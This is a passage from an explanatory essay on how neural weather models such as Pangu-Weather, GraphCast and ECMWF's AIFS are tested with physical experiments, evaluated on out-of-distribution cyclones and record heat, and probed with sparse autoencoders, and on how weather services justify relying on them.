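To fix this, ECMWF fine-tuned version 2 on older analyses mixed with five months of trial data from the new system. Only one of those months fell in the Arctic winter. In the first months of 2026, version 2's errors in Arctic temperature near the ground were up to 30 percent larger than those of version 1.1 with the old analysis.

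ECMWF called the network's reaction unexpected. Nobody had predicted it from the weights, but a trial run revealed it before the upgrade went live. ECMWF said this was why the new ensemble network had to start on the same day as the new physical model. ECMWF also stopped running the four outside networks.

### Experiments with known answers

A meteorologist who alters a network's inputs knows from physical theory how the atmosphere should respond, even in situations that have never occurred, whereas a sales forecaster often doesn't know what the right response would be.

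Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather with four experiments unlike anything in its training data. They held the atmosphere at its average state and added local disturbances. Steady heating in the tropics produced the nearby winds that theory predicts, and large waves that spread towards the poles. A disturbance in the Pacific jet stream grew into a storm with fronts. When they altered only the pressure pattern, the winds came into balance with it within hours. A low-pressure area over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it started deep enough, but not if they removed the moisture from the air.

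The hurricane result gives a forecaster much of what she would want from an explanation. Hurricanes draw their energy from moist air, and the network's storm did not develop without moisture. If it had, the network would have been relying on something else. Hakim and Masanam concluded that the network encodes realistic physics in all four experiments.

Tobias Selz and George Craig used the same kind of test in 2023 and found a failure. In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose halving the error in the starting data makes forecasts useful for two more days, halving it again adds one day, the next halving adds half a day, and so on. The total gain can never exceed four days, however good the measurements. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect.

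When Selz and Craig added tiny errors to the starting conditions for Pangu-Weather, the errors did not grow as fast as theory and physical models predict. If the atmosphere behaved this way, good enough measurements could extend forecasts without limit. With starting errors as large as those in today's analyses, though, the network behaved much like a physical model. The fault therefore does little harm to tomorrow's forecast, but it would mislead a weather service that used the network to decide whether better satellites were worth buying.

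### Storms and records outside the training data

In 1991 Park and colleagues warned that their neural network for electricity forecasting would make large errors on inputs unlike its training data. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this weakness in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained several versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, one had no Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, and others lacked such cyclones in only one ocean basin. They then tested every version on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

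All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. It had not learned from weaker storms how stronger ones behave, and its overall score did not reveal this. The versions trained without strong cyclones in just one basin did better in that basin, which suggests that they had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere.

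A later study by Sun and colleagues supports this. The storm that flooded Dubai in 2024 brought twice as much rain as any storm from that region in the training data, but GraphCast forecast it eight days ahead. The researchers attributed the model's success to similar storms in other regions.

Neural networks can forecast a storm poorly when it behaves unusually, even if its strength is familiar. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physical models overall, but did worse on rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

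In a study that first appeared in 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three neural networks (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the Chinese network FuXi) on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. HRES had smaller errors at nearly all forecast ranges. The networks forecast too few records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence of a structural limit on what such networks can forecast.

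Another possible explanation is blur, which occurs because a network trained on squared errors forecasts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 30 percent chance of reaching 42 and a 70 percent chance of reaching 36. The network will forecast 0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × 36 = 37.8, and will not forecast a record on any such day. A single run of a physical model will sometimes give 42. If a researcher scores only the days when the record fell, the physical model will look much better, even if the network's average reflects the chances correctly.

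*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing ensembles. Neural ensembles were clearly better than ECMWF's physical ensemble at forecasting extreme heat over land, in every region and at every forecast range studied. The neural ensembles also missed fewer records, and measurements from weather stations confirmed the results. *Beyond the record* also disputes the claim that neural models generally fail when weather exceeds past extremes.

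For heat, this is a convincing answer to Zhang and colleagues, but it does not explain the result of the experiment with the missing cyclones. Sun and colleagues trained versions of one network in the same way on different data, so blur cannot explain why removing the strong storms made such a difference. A temperature that breaks the record in one place is ordinary in hotter places, so the training data contain many examples of it, but data with strong cyclones removed everywhere contain no comparable examples.

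Real training data include strong cyclones, and neural ensembles forecast them well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three such ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational ones improved on the physical ensemble's CRPS by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. The remaining risk is a storm unlike any in the network's training data, from any part of the world.

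### A cyclone feature inside GraphCast

Researchers have also begun to examine the networks' hidden states. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast, as Mishra did on Chronos, to break down the hidden state at each mesh point into a few features. When mapped over the globe, some features matched tropical cyclones, and others matched sea ice or atmospheric rivers, which are narrow bands of moist air. When they altered a cyclone feature during a forecast, the predicted hurricane changed in a physically consistent way.

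That is better evidence than a map alone, because it shows that the feature can influence the forecast. It still doesn't explain why a particular hurricane turns north on Thursday, or show whether the network will forecast a stronger one accurately. Autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features, just as the airline networks reached different weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet applied such methods extensively to weather networks.

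### How weather services justify their reliance

ECMWF justifies its use of the AIFS by citing the system's accuracy, checks that the forecasts make physical sense, and the continued use of the physical model. It does not claim to understand how the AIFS reaches a forecast. *Anemoi*, ECMWF's article about the software it shares with national weather services, also stresses traceability, verification and monitoring. Traceability lets a service reconstruct which data and settings produced a model, which helps it find the source of a fault but does not explain why the model made a particular forecast.

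ECMWF says it aims to combine the strengths of neural and physical models, not to replace physical modelling. European flood forecasters can already see the AIFS forecast beside the physical ensemble. Germany, Canada and the United States also run neural models. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* describes a project in which 17 national services are working out how to use neural networks throughout the forecasting process. It says that today's operational networks still rely on conventional analyses.

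This resembles how the electric utilities scored their networks daily and kept an older method in reserve. Weather services can go further, without reading the network's weights, because they can use theory to decide what to test. They can remove the moisture and see whether the hurricane disappears, or look for the Hadley circulation in the output. If the network fails, they can add a limit or retrain it, then repeat the test.

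But somebody has to think of each test, and a pass applies only to the network tested. Hakim and Masanam's results for Pangu-Weather do not show that the AIFS would pass the same tests, and every round of fine-tuning changes a network's weights. New models also reach the public before anyone has tested them on every kind of dangerous weather. Google released WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026, and C5N's *Google presentó WeatherNext 3, un pronosticador del clima con IA* reported that the company had not yet evaluated it specifically on extreme events such as *danas*, the isolated storm systems that can cause severe floods in Spain.

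The physical model is also not a fully independent check, because both systems start from the same analysis and an error there can affect both forecasts. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the centre's prototype network, now running in real time, which avoids this problem by learning from observations alone. It needs neither the reanalysis nor the daily analysis. So far it uses only some of the available observations, and it must handle gaps and delays in them.

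For forecasts several weeks ahead, even the record of accuracy builds up slowly, because the useful signals at that range come largely from events that happen only a few times a year, such as sudden warmings of the stratosphere. The developers of the experimental six-week network therefore kept five years, 2007 to 2011, out of its training. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that the network matches the physical ensemble from the second week to the sixth, with markedly smaller systematic errors. A water manager who uses it to plan reservoir levels a month ahead will still need several years to find out how well it forecasts for her own river.
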